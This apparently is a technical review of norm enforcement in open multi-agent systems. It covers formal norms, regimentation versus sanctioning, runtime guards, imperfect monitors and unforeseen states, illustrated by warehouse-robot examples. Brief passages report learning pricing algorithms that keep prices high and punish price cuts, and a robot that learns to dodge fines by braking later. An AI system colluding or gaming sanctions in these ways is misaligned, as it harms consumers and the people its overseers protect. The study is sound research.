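# Enforcing norms in open multi-agent systems with unforeseen states

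## Norms, enforcement and the difference between closed and open systems

A multi-agent system is a set of programs or robots, called agents, that share an environment and each choose their own actions. Examples include robots on a warehouse floor, trading programs in a market, and AI assistants that negotiate for different owners. Because no single program decides what the whole system does, designers have long borrowed the idea of norms from human societies to try to keep the system's behaviour acceptable. A norm is a standard that marks some behaviour as required, permitted or forbidden.

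A system is closed if its designer has a complete model of it, covering every situation it can reach, every action and the result of each action. The designer of a closed system can enforce a norm with a mathematical guarantee. Most deployed systems are open, because strangers' agents join, nobody can look inside the agents, or the world produces situations that no model contains. In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described working systems of advanced agents as rare and often highly controlled, with automated warehouses as an example, but this description was soon out of date. By April 2026, more than 150 organisations supported Agent2Agent (A2A), a common language that agents from different vendors use to find each other and hand over tasks, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major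 Cloud Platforms* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists production use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones, where Huawei's assistant Celia passes long-running jobs to agents inside apps.

### What a norm is and what enforcing one takes

Researchers have never settled on one definition of a norm. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, do without one and list, after the philosopher von Wright, what a complete prescription has to contain: who must obey, what they must do or avoid, in which circumstances, and whether the norm obliges, permits or prohibits. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, turn much the same list into a formula with four slots:

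$$(cond;\ Z(\varphi);\ d;\ san)$$

The norm comes into force in a state where the condition *cond* holds. $Z$ is either $O$, an obligation to bring about $\varphi$, or $F$, a prohibition of $\varphi$. The norm lapses at the deadline $d$, and an agent that breaks it before then incurs the sanction *san*. One example is a road on which cars must stay below 15 km/h, with a €10,000 fine for violations.

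Any obligation can be written as a prohibition, and vice versa. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, express this as $O\alpha \Leftrightarrow F\neg\alpha \Leftrightarrow \neg P\neg\alpha$. Obliging an agent to do something is the same as forbidding it not to, or denying it permission not to. A prohibition on stopping is therefore an obligation to keep moving, an equivalence that is trivial in logic but causes problems with real vehicles.

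The discussion so far treats norms as rules that a designer writes, but groups also have norms that nobody wrote. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, define these by behaviour alone, as regularities that members of a community maintain by rewarding or punishing one another, and that could have turned out differently in another community under similar conditions. Animals in a dry landscape that all drink from one water source have no norm of drinking there, because the landscape produces the pattern, not the other animals. Pricing algorithms come much closer to having a norm. In a simulated market that Calvano and colleagues built in 2020, learning algorithms kept prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts with temporary price wars, and 1,000 runs with identical settings ended at varying prices. Anagnou and Salge object that definitions in the older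 multi-agent literature presuppose agents whose mechanisms the experimenter designed, whereas the mechanisms of language models may be unknown.

Enforcing a written norm means stating it, detecting violations, responding to them, and changing the norm when it has bad results.

A norm can be stated as a formula or in plain English. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the agents are language models whose prompts contain norms such as "do not post toxic content."

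A monitor is the component or person that detects whether an agent has violated a norm. In *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018) survey who does this. Bodies with legal authority monitor compliance with laws, and peers monitor compliance with social norms. In software, the monitor is either one central observer or several that pool their observations. Some of the work they cover allows for monitors that err or see only part of what happens, but much formal work assumes perfect detection. Dell'Anna and colleagues give every norm a perfect monitor, and *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* posits an oracle, a function that takes the transcript of an agent's behaviour and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for none. This assumption is reasonable for studying the other three tasks in isolation, but unforeseen states tend to cause problems in detection first.

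The system can respond by either preventing the forbidden act or penalising it, a choice discussed below. Dell'Anna and colleagues' road example shows why a norm might also need to change. The road is 10 km long, and the designer wants no car on it for more than 35 minutes, but a car that obeys the 15 km/h limit needs 40. Raising the limit to 20 km/h cuts the trip to 30 minutes and solves the problem. Cutting the fine to €5 would also solve it, because more drivers would ignore the limit. Either step is a norm revision, a change to a norm or its sanction while the system is in use. Agents can also revise norms themselves. In *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010), agents that share a resource can open a vote on the sharing rules at any time, and a further vote on the rules for voting.

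### States, runs and vocabulary

Proving that a norm will hold requires a model of the system, usually a transition system. Dell'Anna and colleagues write this as $M = (S, T, s_0, V)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $T$ is the set of moves between them, $s_0$ is the starting state and $V$ assigns to each state the facts true in it.

One example is a warehouse with a single narrow corridor between the storage and packing areas. Two basic facts, *inCorridor* and *moving*, are enough to model one robot there. They form the vocabulary, the set of basic facts that a norm and its monitor can refer to. The model has four states.

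| State | Situation | Facts true | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | waiting at the storage end | none | $s_0$, $s_1$ |
| $s_1$ | driving through the corridor | *inCorridor*, *moving* | $s_0$, $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ |
| $s_2$ | standing in the corridor | *inCorridor* | $s_1$, $s_2$ |
| $s_3$ | waiting at the packing end | none | $s_1$, $s_3$ |

A run is one unending sequence of states that the system could pass through. A robot that shuttles back and forth for ever produces $s_0 s_1 s_3 s_1 s_0 \dots$, and one that breaks down on its first trip produces $s_0 s_1 s_2 s_2 s_2 \dots$. A norm sorts the runs into those that violate it and those that do not. "Never stop in the corridor" becomes

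$$(inCorridor;\ F(\neg moving);\ \neg inCorridor;\ fine)$$

and every run that passes through $s_2$ violates it.

The same facts hold in states $s_0$ and $s_3$, so a monitor with this vocabulary cannot distinguish the storage end from the packing end. This does no harm here, because the norm treats both ends alike. Every vocabulary fails to distinguish some situations, and the designer assumes that the norm treats those situations alike.

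The model is also tiny. A second robot raises the number of combined states to as many as 16, and ten robots raise it to about a million, even without accounting for dropped boxes, flat batteries or people.

### Preventing and penalising

Regimentation is enforcement that makes a forbidden action impossible. In the model, it removes steps between states. If the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$ is removed, no run can reach $s_2$. A guard can do this while the system runs. It is a function that disables some next states based on what has happened so far. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a railway platform behind a fence, with a gate that opens only for a valid ticket.

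Sanctioning leaves the action possible and penalises it afterwards. Terms differ from paper to paper. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) contrasts regimented with regulated enforcement, while Derakhshan and colleagues use "enforcement" only for sanctioning. In *Changing the Rules of the Game*, Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025) express both regimentation and sanctioning as edits to a model. Regimentation redirects the forbidden move back to the state it started from, while sanctioning lets the move go through and makes an extra fact, *fine*, true in the resulting state.

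Derakhshan and colleagues argue that a designer who can prevent violations may still permit them because norms conflict, and the designer may be unable or unwilling to settle every conflict in advance. Some violations also do no harm once the violator has paid for them. For example, a library may benefit more from collecting a fine on an overdue book that nobody else wants than from having the book on the shelf.

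Regimentation is also technically ill-suited to obligations. It works for prohibitions because a designer can disable an action, but Derakhshan and colleagues point out that an agent left with only one available action may still not perform it. Andrighetto and colleagues make a similar point about paying for goods, where the seller can withhold the product but nobody can force an autonomous buyer to pay.

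Sanctions also depend on what Anagnou and Salge call a stake. A penalty changes behaviour only if the agent acts as though it has something to lose and the enforcer can take that thing away.

### Three senses of "open"

The word "open" covers three different properties in this literature, and a system can have any of them without the others.

Derakhshan and colleagues call a system open if any agent that can connect may join, whatever person or organisation it represents. They contrast this with early deployed systems, such as a network for settling cross-border motor insurance claims, where every agent represented one of a group of insurers that did business with each other.

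A system can also be open in the sense that its agents' internals are hidden. In his 2010 definition, Artikis says that people often classify a system as open when parties with competing interests developed its agents and there is no access to an agent's internal state. He adds that members of such a system may break its rules by accident or on purpose. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, version 0.2.1, hides internals by design. It lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, so that agents can collaborate without sharing their thoughts, plans or tools. Later versions let an agent provide a cryptographically signed description of itself, which verifies the agent's identity but doesn't reveal how it makes decisions.

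The remaining property is an open world, which produces states nobody listed. Dell'Anna and colleagues consider it often infeasible for a designer to anticipate every state that a system and its surroundings can reach. *Work Agents* (2026) calls this "work openness" and treats it as a matter of degree, from a task world specified in advance to one that the agent discovers while it works. In one of its examples, an agent receives a request to unlock a bank card. It has to find the relevant policy, inspect the card, discover a security hold that the request didn't mention and that forbids the unlocking, and offer to pass the case to the security team.

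Simulated firefighting shows that a system can have some of these properties without the others. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on a grid where firefighters drop out when they run short of suppressant ("agent openness") and fires ignite and burn out ("task openness"). In its formal model, each new fire adds a task and gives every agent one new action, suppressing that fire, so the number of possible states has no upper limit. Yet all the firefighters run one shared policy that the researchers trained, and every new task is a fire with a location and a size. The system is open in how many tasks can appear but closed in what kind, so a norm about fires covers every new task. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that varies different kinds of openness in separate tracks: passengers appear over time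 in the ride-sharing track, the team of attackers changes in the cybersecurity track, and the agents' own range and capacity vary in a bonus wildfire track.

The agents in Artikis's resource-sharing protocol are black boxes with conflicting goals, but the protocol lists every role, every kind of request and the effect of each in enough detail for a program to prove properties of it. In a warehouse where one company owns all the robots, membership is closed and the engineers can read the code, but unforeseen events still happen, such as a box falling off a shelf or somebody walking in.

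Two standard sources seem to disagree about whether open systems should prevent violations or penalise them. Dastani and colleagues hold that regimentation, which prevents violations, does not apply to open systems, so monitoring is indispensable there. Andrighetto and colleagues advise nearly the opposite, that only regimented norms remain when a designer can assume nothing about an agent's attitudes or how it decides. Much of the conflict disappears once three senses of "open" are distinguished, though neither approach is a safe default for a system that is open in all three. Hidden internals weaken sanctioning because nobody knows which penalty, if any, the agent will mind. Open membership weakens it further because an agent that dislikes the penalties can leave. An open world weakens regimentation because blocking an action can be right in every state of the model and wrong in a state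 outside it.

### Three kinds of unforeseen state

Unforeseen states come in three kinds, which call for different repairs. This classification is original to this report, and a single incident can belong to more than one kind.

A state can be *missing* from the model. No state in the corridor table combines *moving* with being outside the corridor, but this combination occurs if a robot's brakes fail at the packing end and it rolls off towards the loading dock. The monitor cannot match it to any state, and a proof about all runs of the model does not cover it. Engadget's *Amazon made a vest to keep robots from pummeling humans* (2019) relays reports that a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent in December 2018, and 24 workers went to hospital. Probably no robot traffic model had a state for that. Adding a missing state is formally simple, but it is hard to know which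 state to add. Galimullin and colleagues have an operator that adds a state with every fact false and every action looping back to the state itself, and the modeller then fills in the facts and the moves.

Two states can be *indistinguishable* in the monitor's vocabulary, meaning that the same basic facts are true in both even though the norm ought to treat them differently. This is more dangerous than a missing state because the monitor returns a verdict as usual, with no sign of a problem. Fixing it requires a new word, and a sensor or person to establish when the word applies. Language models may make it easier to add the word. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents them as an alternative that needs no formal encoding of norms and can take context into account, which would widen a monitor's vocabulary to roughly what English can express. The sensor or person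 would still be necessary, because a language model given only a log of positions and speeds can't detect what is on the floor any more than a formula can.

Finally, a state can be *misjudged*. The designer foresaw it and the vocabulary can describe it, but applying the norm as worded gives a result that its purpose does not support. Derakhshan and colleagues give the example of the British rule to drive on the left. When a landslip blocks the left lane, it would be absurd to hit the rubble or wait for someone to clear it, so a careful driver passes on the right. They also explain why norms have this weakness. "Keep off the grass" is meant to protect the grass, and its author could have written "the grass must stay in good condition" instead. But then nobody could be sure of having complied, and a conscientious visitor might feel bound to water the lawn, pull up weeds and restrain other visitors.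 Norms about actions are easy to follow and check, but they go wrong when following them does not serve their purpose. Economists study a related problem in incomplete contracts, which leave some contingencies unaddressed.

### A person in the corridor

Suppose two robots, A and B, are in the corridor under the norm "never stop in the corridor". The norm is sensible because one stationary robot in a narrow corridor holds up everything behind it. Vision Systems Design's *Amazon is testing an autonomous and collaborative robot* lists as a drawback of autonomous robots that they stop when they detect an obstacle, which creates choke points in the movement of goods.

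A worker has fallen halfway along the corridor. A's obstacle sensor detects something ahead and A stops. B, a few metres behind, stops too. Anyone watching would approve, but the monitor receives two facts about each robot, finds *inCorridor* true and *moving* false for both, and reports two violations. It has applied the norm correctly to the facts it has, but the vocabulary has no term for a person, so a robot that stops for a casualty and one that stops for no reason are both in $s_2$.

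Regimentation removes the step from $s_1$, where the robot is in the corridor and moving, to $s_2$. A's command to stop then has no effect or, in Galimullin and colleagues' version, leads back to $s_1$. A drives into the person, although the guarantee that no robot stands still in the corridor holds throughout.

Suppose instead that A has an emergency brake that the controller cannot override. Then A stops, because forbidding a stop means requiring the wheels to turn, and the controller cannot enforce that against the brake. The worker is safe from A, but the guarantee is now false, and other parts of the system may depend on it. If B's designer chose a following distance that assumes no robot ever stops in the corridor, B runs into the back of A.

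Under sanctioning, A can stop, but the system fines it for doing so. Whether A stops depends on how it weighs the fine against what its sensor has detected. If its builder gave avoiding collisions a high priority, A stops, which is the right outcome, although both robots are penalized for doing what they should. If A learns from its fines, it may brake later next time, or not at all. If A belongs to another company, the warehouse operator cannot inspect its internals to find out which kind of robot it is.

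The fines can also mislead whoever revises the norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe frequent violation as a sign that a norm is too weak, and a higher fine as one remedy. Their framework also checks whether the system meets its overall objectives, but this safeguard helps here only if those objectives include preventing injuries and injuries are measured. A log of only corridor positions and movement would show robots repeatedly breaking the rule, and a revision based on that log alone would raise the fine for stopping for people. Sanctioning is still the better option in this example, because it leaves the robots able to stop, which the designer did not know would be necessary.

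The lasting repair is to add a new word, *personAhead*, and change the norm's condition to *inCorridor* and not *personAhead*. The deadline must also change so that the norm lapses when *personAhead* becomes true, because a norm that has come into force stays in force until its deadline, and a robot may be well inside the corridor before anyone falls. In Dell'Anna and colleagues' terms, both edits are relaxations, since fewer runs count as violations.

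Amazon has changed how its warehouse robots avoid workers. Workers who had to step onto the robots' floor used to mark out the grid cells where they would be so that the traffic planner could route robots around them, an Amazon Robotics vice president said in remarks reprinted by Retail Gazette. The company then gave them a vest that robots can detect from farther away. Amazon says the robots slow down or change their route around the wearer, and stop if they come too close. Because the new system detects the vest rather than the person, a visitor without one is protected only by the robots' ordinary obstacle avoidance. Retail Gazette also cites a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration finding that robot accidents happen mostly in non-routine conditions, which designers are least likely to have modelled.

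Four questions apply to the corridor and to every later case: what the designers modelled, what they left out, what enforcement did when the omission mattered, and who made up for the omission. The last question is easy to overlook. At Amazon, workers at first made up for it by marking out cells by hand before going to pick something up off the floor, and engineers later built the vest.

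## Robots on a grid and runtime guards: norms with a complete model

In the early 1990s, Stanford planned to put about 100 mobile robots in a new building, each programmed separately by members of the computer science department. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) used this plan in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* to explain why two obvious ways of coordinating robots fail. A single programmer controlling all the robots would have to rework the whole system whenever a robot joined or left. If the robots negotiated each time their paths crossed, or appealed to a central controller, the number of requests could become unmanageable.

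Their alternative is a social law, a restriction that every programmer builds into their own robot and expects other programmers to build into theirs. For example, if all robots keep to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages.

### Traffic laws on a grid

The model is an $n \times n$ grid with $m$ robots. In each time step, a robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is, and two robots in one cell count as a collision. Robots receive target cells at random times. A good traffic law must rule out collisions and still let every robot reach its targets, preferably by a short route.

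Traffic Law 1 works for robots with no sensors. They all follow one fixed loop through every cell of the grid, advancing one cell per step, so the gaps between them never change and they cannot collide. They also reach every target, but slowly. On a 100 × 100 grid the loop has 10,000 cells, so a robot whose target is the cell just behind it needs 9,999 steps to get there.

Traffic Law 2 assumes that robots can detect others in adjacent cells and that they are sparse, with $m$ growing no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, or roughly ten robots on the 100 × 100 grid. The law divides the floor into squares of side $2m$ using one-way lanes that alternate in direction. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and robots travelling along columns win ties. A robot whose target lies inside a square follows a prescribed route in and out. A trip that takes $t$ steps on an empty floor takes about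 $t + 2n$ under this law, plus a term that becomes negligible on large grids. A trip as long as the grid's side therefore takes about three times as long. Long trips use almost no extra energy, because robots can switch off while they wait.

Both laws depend on what the robots can perceive. Shoham and Tennenholtz compare this to a law against littering, which presupposes that people can recognise litter and public places. So a limited vocabulary constrains the agents that must follow a norm as well as the monitor that checks it. Traffic Law 2 also has a clause similar to the corridor norm, under which a robot may not stop unless the robot in front of it has stopped or another clause requires it to. The exception covers a robot ahead but not a fallen worker, because the grid contains only robots.

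Nobody enforces either law. The theorems assume that every programmer complies, but a robot can break that assumption by accident. If a robot's battery dies on the loop of Traffic Law 1, the robot behind, which has no sensors, drives into it. On the lanes of Traffic Law 2, the robots behind would detect the stopped robot and queue, avoiding a collision but not reaching their targets. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that they assumed away most of what makes a system open. They end their paper by asking how vulnerable such a society is to rogue agents, and what designers should do when they do not know the agents in advance or when the agents change over time.

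### The cost of finding a law

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed their traffic laws by hand. To find out whether a computer could design such laws, they needed a general definition of a good one. In their model, a social law states the conditions under which agents may not take each action. The designer labels some states "focal", meaning that agents may need to travel between them. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states $s$ and $s'$, an agent in $s$ has a plan that obeys the law and is certain to reach $s'$, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A collision is one way such a plan could fail. Stricter laws make other agents more predictable but leave each agent fewer actions to plan with, so a useful law must restrict agents enough to make these plans reliable while still allowing the actions the plans require.

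Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete in the number of states. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. The proof takes a standard logic puzzle, which asks for true or false values that make a list of clauses true, and converts it into a law-design problem. In the converted problem, the action "x is true" has its desired effect only if the law bans the action "x is false", so anyone who finds a useful law has also solved the puzzle.

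This result is less of a problem because the designer has to find the law only once, before the system starts. The problem also becomes tractable if agents are modular. A robot's state then consists of a few components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. For instance, a rule about shutting windows doesn't affect where a robot is on the floor.

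These laws are static, so a law that forbids an action in some state forbids it every time that state recurs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, show that static laws are sometimes too weak. In their example, a producer makes one item per round and two consumers both keep asking for it. If a static law forbids serving one of the consumers, that consumer never gets anything. If it forbids neither, the producer could serve the same consumer forever. None of these laws guarantees that both consumers eventually get an item.

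Huang and colleagues solve this by giving the norm a memory. They add *normative states*, which can record things such as whose turn it is, and a rule for moving from one state to the next. If the turn rotates after every round and the producer must serve whoever's turn it is, both consumers get their items. Such norms are harder to design, however. Deciding whether a suitable one exists is EXPTIME-complete, which means that in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the system and its objective. Huang and colleagues still call the result encouraging, because it shows that a computer can always settle the question and that the number of normative states has a limit.

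The norms can vary with circumstances, but they are not revised. In one of the paper's examples, a society has different norms in peacetime and wartime, and the designer has to include war in the model and specify the wartime norms beforehand.

### Whether a newcomer can learn the norms

A robot that joins the system later may not know which norms are in force. Huang and colleagues assume that the newcomer has a list of possible normative systems, exactly one of which applies, and that the newcomer can observe only part of what happens. They ask whether it will work out which system applies no matter how it behaves and, if not, whether some way of behaving would reveal it.

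The example again has a single producer making one item per round, but now with many consumers. The newcomer knows that the producer serves consumers either in a fixed rotation or in the order they asked, but sees only who is currently waiting. If every consumer asks at the start and asks again immediately after being served, both systems serve consumers in the same order forever, so the newcomer can never tell them apart by watching.

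Huang and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to let the newcomer cancel a request and submit it again. Under first come, first served, doing this at least twice lets other consumers get in ahead of it, while under rotation its place stays the same. The newcomer can therefore tell which norm is in force, but only if it thinks to try this. The second is for the designer to replace the rotation with one that skips every second consumer, so that the order of service reveals the norm however the newcomer behaves. The paper does not mention that this rotation can be worse than the original, because with one producer and an even number of consumers it never reaches half of them.

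The stronger property is easier to check. A computer can decide in polynomial time whether the newcomer will learn the norms however it behaves. Deciding whether some course of action would reveal them is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it may take a very long time. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest running the quick test first.

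Huang and colleagues make the strong assumption that a newcomer has a list of candidate norms. They defend it by arguing that an agent usually enters a kind of system its builder had in mind, and that a completely modelled system has only finitely many norms that differ in effect. A stranger's agent entering an open system may have no such list, or one that lacks the right norm. They also assume that a newcomer will follow the norms once it has learned them.

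### Guards

A guard disables some moves while the system runs, so there is no need to assume that agents will obey the norms. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies guards operated by an organisation that stands between the agents and their environment. A guard takes account of the history, which is the sequence of states so far, so it can allow a move on one occasion and block it on another. This makes it less restrictive than deleting the move at design time.

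Formally, a guard is a function

$$g : H \to 2^S$$

where $H$ is the set of possible histories and $2^S$ is the set of all subsets of the states. For each history $h$, the set $g(h)$ contains the states that the system may enter next.

A guard is *deadlock-free* if $g(h)$ is never empty for any history that can occur under the guard, so that the system always has somewhere to go. Let $N$ be the set of runs that comply with the norm, and let $R_g$ be the set of runs that remain possible under the guard. If at least one run complies, a deadlock-free guard *enforces* the norm when

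$$\emptyset \neq R_g \subseteq N$$

and enforces it *perfectly* when $R_g = N$. Perfect enforcement stops every violation and leaves every compliant run available. A guard that blocks too much can still enforce a norm, but it takes away freedom that the agents could have used without breaking the norm.

Alechina and colleagues write their norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about runs. The two most important kinds are *safety* norms, which require that something bad never happens, and *liveness* norms, which require that something good eventually happens. Their simplest forms are $\Box p$ ("$p$ always holds") and $\Diamond p$ ("$p$ eventually holds"). A run that breaks a safety norm does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can repair the breach. For a norm of the form $\Diamond p$ there is in general no such moment, because $p$ might still come true later.

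### A norm that no guard enforces perfectly

The smallest example in the paper has two states. The system can stay in $s_0$ or move to $s_1$, and once in $s_1$ it stays there. The fact $p$ is true only in $s_1$. The norm is $\Diamond p$, so the only behaviour it forbids is staying in $s_0$ forever.

A guard that always requires the next state to be $s_1$ enforces this norm, but it also blocks compliant runs that wait in $s_0$ for a few steps before moving. A guard that allows both states whenever the system is in $s_0$ permits all the compliant runs, but also the run that never leaves $s_0$.

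No guard can both enforce the norm and permit every compliant run. However many steps the system has spent in $s_0$, it could still move to $s_1$, so a guard that permits every compliant run must always allow one more step of waiting, and therefore allows waiting forever. The designer can enforce the norm by setting a limit, such as 10 or 1,000 steps, but a higher limit would always leave the agent more freedom.

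The paper generalises this reasoning with the canonical guard, which permits a step whenever at least one compliant run continues from it. The canonical guard fails here because it permits endless delay, and whenever it fails to enforce a norm, no guard can enforce that norm perfectly.

In the language of norms, $\Diamond p$ is an obligation without a deadline. Adding a deadline solves the problem, because "reach $s_1$ within five steps" fails at a definite moment, and a guard can block the step that would make it fail. However, somebody has to choose the number of steps.

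### How far ahead a guard must look

The difficulty with enforcing safety norms is recognizing early enough that a violation is coming. The paper's second example has six abstract states. The table adds a warehouse interpretation in which $p$ means that the fire exit is clear.

| State | Interpretation | $p$ | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | robot at a fork | true | $s_1$, $s_4$ |
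| $s_1$ | at the top of a one-way ramp | true | $s_2$ |
| $s_2$ | at the bottom of the ramp | true | $s_3$ |
| $s_3$ | stuck in front of the fire exit | false | $s_3$ |
| $s_4$ | in a side aisle | true | $s_5$ |
| $s_5$ | in a charging bay | true | $s_5$ |

The norm is $\Box p$. Only one run from $s_0$ complies, $s_0 s_4 s_5 s_5 \dots$, and a guard that sends the robot into the side aisle enforces the norm perfectly.

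Suppose, however, that the guard looks only two steps ahead. At the fork it compares $s_0 s_1 s_2$ with $s_0 s_4 s_5$. The fire exit stays clear in both, so the guard permits both, and the robot may drive to the top of the ramp. From there, $s_3$ is two steps away, so the guard blocks the move to $s_2$. Because the ramp is one-way, the robot now has no permitted move, even though it has not violated the norm.

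With a lookahead of three steps, the guard compares $s_0 s_1 s_2 s_3$ with $s_0 s_4 s_5 s_5$ while the robot is still at the fork. It finds the blocked exit at the end of the ramp and permits only the side aisle.

A longer ramp would need a longer lookahead. For norms of the form $\Box p$, a lookahead equal to the number of states is always enough. A path of that length must visit some state twice, and if $p$ has held all along, the system can repeat the loop forever without a violation. Alechina and colleagues prove that a sufficiently long lookahead lets the canonical guard enforce any safety norm perfectly, but for some norms the lookahead must be as long as the model's longest path without a repeated state. A guard can also enforce liveness norms, though not perfectly in general, if its lookahead is long enough to find the shortest route to a state where $p$ holds.

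Enforcing $\Box p$ requires only one step of lookahead if the agent can stay put in every state and every starting state has some compliant run. If $p$ holds now, the agent can keep it true by staying put. Much practical safety engineering depends on being able to stop safely like this, which a norm such as "never stop in the corridor" rules out.

### A precomputed list of bad states

A guard doesn't need to look ahead if the designer lists the states to avoid beforehand. This method applies to *state-based* safety norms, which require that some condition on the current state and a fixed number of following steps always holds. The algorithm starts with a list of the states that break the norm. It then adds every state whose moves all lead to states already on the list, and repeats this until there are no more to add.

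In the six-state example, the list starts with $s_3$. The only move from $s_2$ leads to $s_3$, so $s_2$ is added, and then $s_1$ is added for the same reason. The fork $s_0$ stays off the list because the system can move from it to $s_4$ instead. The finished list is $\{s_1, s_2, s_3\}$. While the system runs, the guard checks one step ahead and blocks any move into a listed state, which is enough for perfect enforcement.

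Computing the list takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of moves, which is trivial for six states. But ten robots on Shoham and Tennenholtz's 100 × 100 grid can occupy $10^{40}$ combinations of cells, counting collisions, which is too many for any computer to list. Traffic Law 2 covers all of them because its proof uses the structure of the lanes instead of checking each combination. A hand-made law can therefore work at a scale where a general algorithm cannot, but somebody has to find the right structure.

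More general questions are harder even for small models. Given an arbitrary norm and a deadlock-free guard, both written in temporal logic, deciding whether the guard enforces the norm is PSPACE-hard and in 2EXPTIME. The upper bound means that some algorithm can decide this in time that grows like $2^{2^k}$, where $k$ measures the size of the problem. At $k = 10$, this number has 309 digits. Checking whether a guard is deadlock-free has the same upper bound. Deciding enforcement is still PSPACE-complete when the norm is a safety or liveness norm and the guard depends only on basic facts about the present state. Alechina and colleagues therefore recommend constructing a guard that a theorem already covers, such as the canonical guard with enough lookahead or the guard that uses the list of bad states, rather than writing a guard and then trying to verify it.

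### One unmodelled move

All of these guarantees require the organisation that runs the guard to have "a finite transition system describing all possible multi-agent system behaviours". It must also have observed everything that has happened perfectly and remember all of it.

The following extension of the six-state example is original to this report. Suppose that the robot's brakes sometimes fail as it drives from the side aisle into the charging bay, so that it rolls on and comes to rest in front of the fire exit. The command "drive from $s_4$ to $s_5$" now has two possible outcomes, $s_5$ and $s_3$, but the model contains only $s_5$. The guard permits the command because, according to the model, it leads to the charging bay. The brakes fail, and the system follows the run

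$$s_0 s_4 s_3 s_3 s_3 \dots$$

which violates $\Box p$ under a guard that enforces $\Box p$ perfectly on the model.

An extra move that the model omits does not always have this effect. If the robot had a separate command for driving from the side aisle to the fire exit, the guard would block it, because after $s_0 s_4$ the guard enables only $s_5$. The guard fails when a step it permits has an outcome missing from the model, because it controls what an agent attempts but not the result.

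The guard also fails after the violation. If it is a function of the whole history, it is undefined for $s_0 s_4 s_3$, which is not a history of the model. If it uses the list of bad states, it blocks the only move from $s_3$ because that move leads to a listed state, so the robot stays in front of the fire exit.

Adding the missing move to the model does not repair the guard. When the algorithm runs again with a move from $s_4$ to $s_3$, it produces the same list, because the side aisle still has a move to the charging bay and the algorithm assumes that the guard can choose between the two moves. The designer also has to record that nobody chooses between these outcomes. In supervisory control, an older theory of how to restrict machines, engineers make this distinction by marking some events as uncontrollable.

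With the brake failure marked in this way, $s_4$ becomes unsafe and both routes from the fork lead to possible or certain violations, so no guard can both keep the system running and guarantee a clear fire exit. A person has to change the warehouse, for example by fitting better brakes or a barrier. Letting the robot wait at the fork would also restore the guarantee, but a robot that waits there for ever never gets charged.

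A guard can do harm even when the model contains every move, as with the robot that cannot stop for a fallen worker. In *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, Criado (2018) considers it unrealistic to assume that a norm's designer has thought of every exception, so preventing every violation is potentially unsafe.

### Monitors that cannot tell runs apart

A complete model is also of limited use if the guard cannot detect which state the system is in. Suppose the guard in the six-state example can detect only whether the fire exit is clear. It then cannot distinguish the ramp from the side aisle, so at the fork it has to permit both or block both. Permitting both lets the robot go down the ramp and block the exit, while blocking both leaves the robot stuck at the fork. A longer lookahead does not help, because the guard lacks information about the current state.

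Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a general account of this problem. They define a monitor as a function that takes the actual run and returns every run it cannot rule out. An ideal monitor returns only the actual run, while other monitors return a larger set. The monitor reports a violation if every run in the set violates the norm, and compliance if every run complies. If the set contains runs of both sorts, the monitor cannot decide.

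A monitor is *sound* if every violation it reports is real, and *complete* if it reports every violation that occurs. The monitors that Bulling and colleagues build from temporal logic formulas are always sound, so the only error they can make is to miss a violation.

The main example is a narrow stretch of road that two cars approach from opposite ends. The norm gives priority to the car from the right and forbids both cars to be on the narrow stretch at once. One simple monitor checks whether the car from the left gets through before the other car. It catches many violations but misses the case in which both cars enter together and leave together. The paper then describes three more specific monitors. The first detects the car from the left entering while the other car is still waiting, the second detects it entering while the other car is already on the narrow stretch, and the third detects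 both cars entering at once. None of the three is complete alone, but together they detect every violation.

Several cheap sensors can therefore replace one expensive sensor if the designer chooses the right set. Checking whether a given set of monitors detects all violations is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether any subset of the available monitors does. Both problems take the full transition system as input. The proof that the three monitors on the narrow road are complete relies on a model in which cars only wait or move forward, so it does not cover a car that reverses.

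If better sensors are too expensive, the designer can weaken the norm until the existing sensors can monitor it. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) uses the example of a road with a 60 mph limit, where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. It correctly reports a car at 80 as a violation, but returns "undefined" for cars at 60 and 70 because it cannot distinguish the legal speed from the illegal one.

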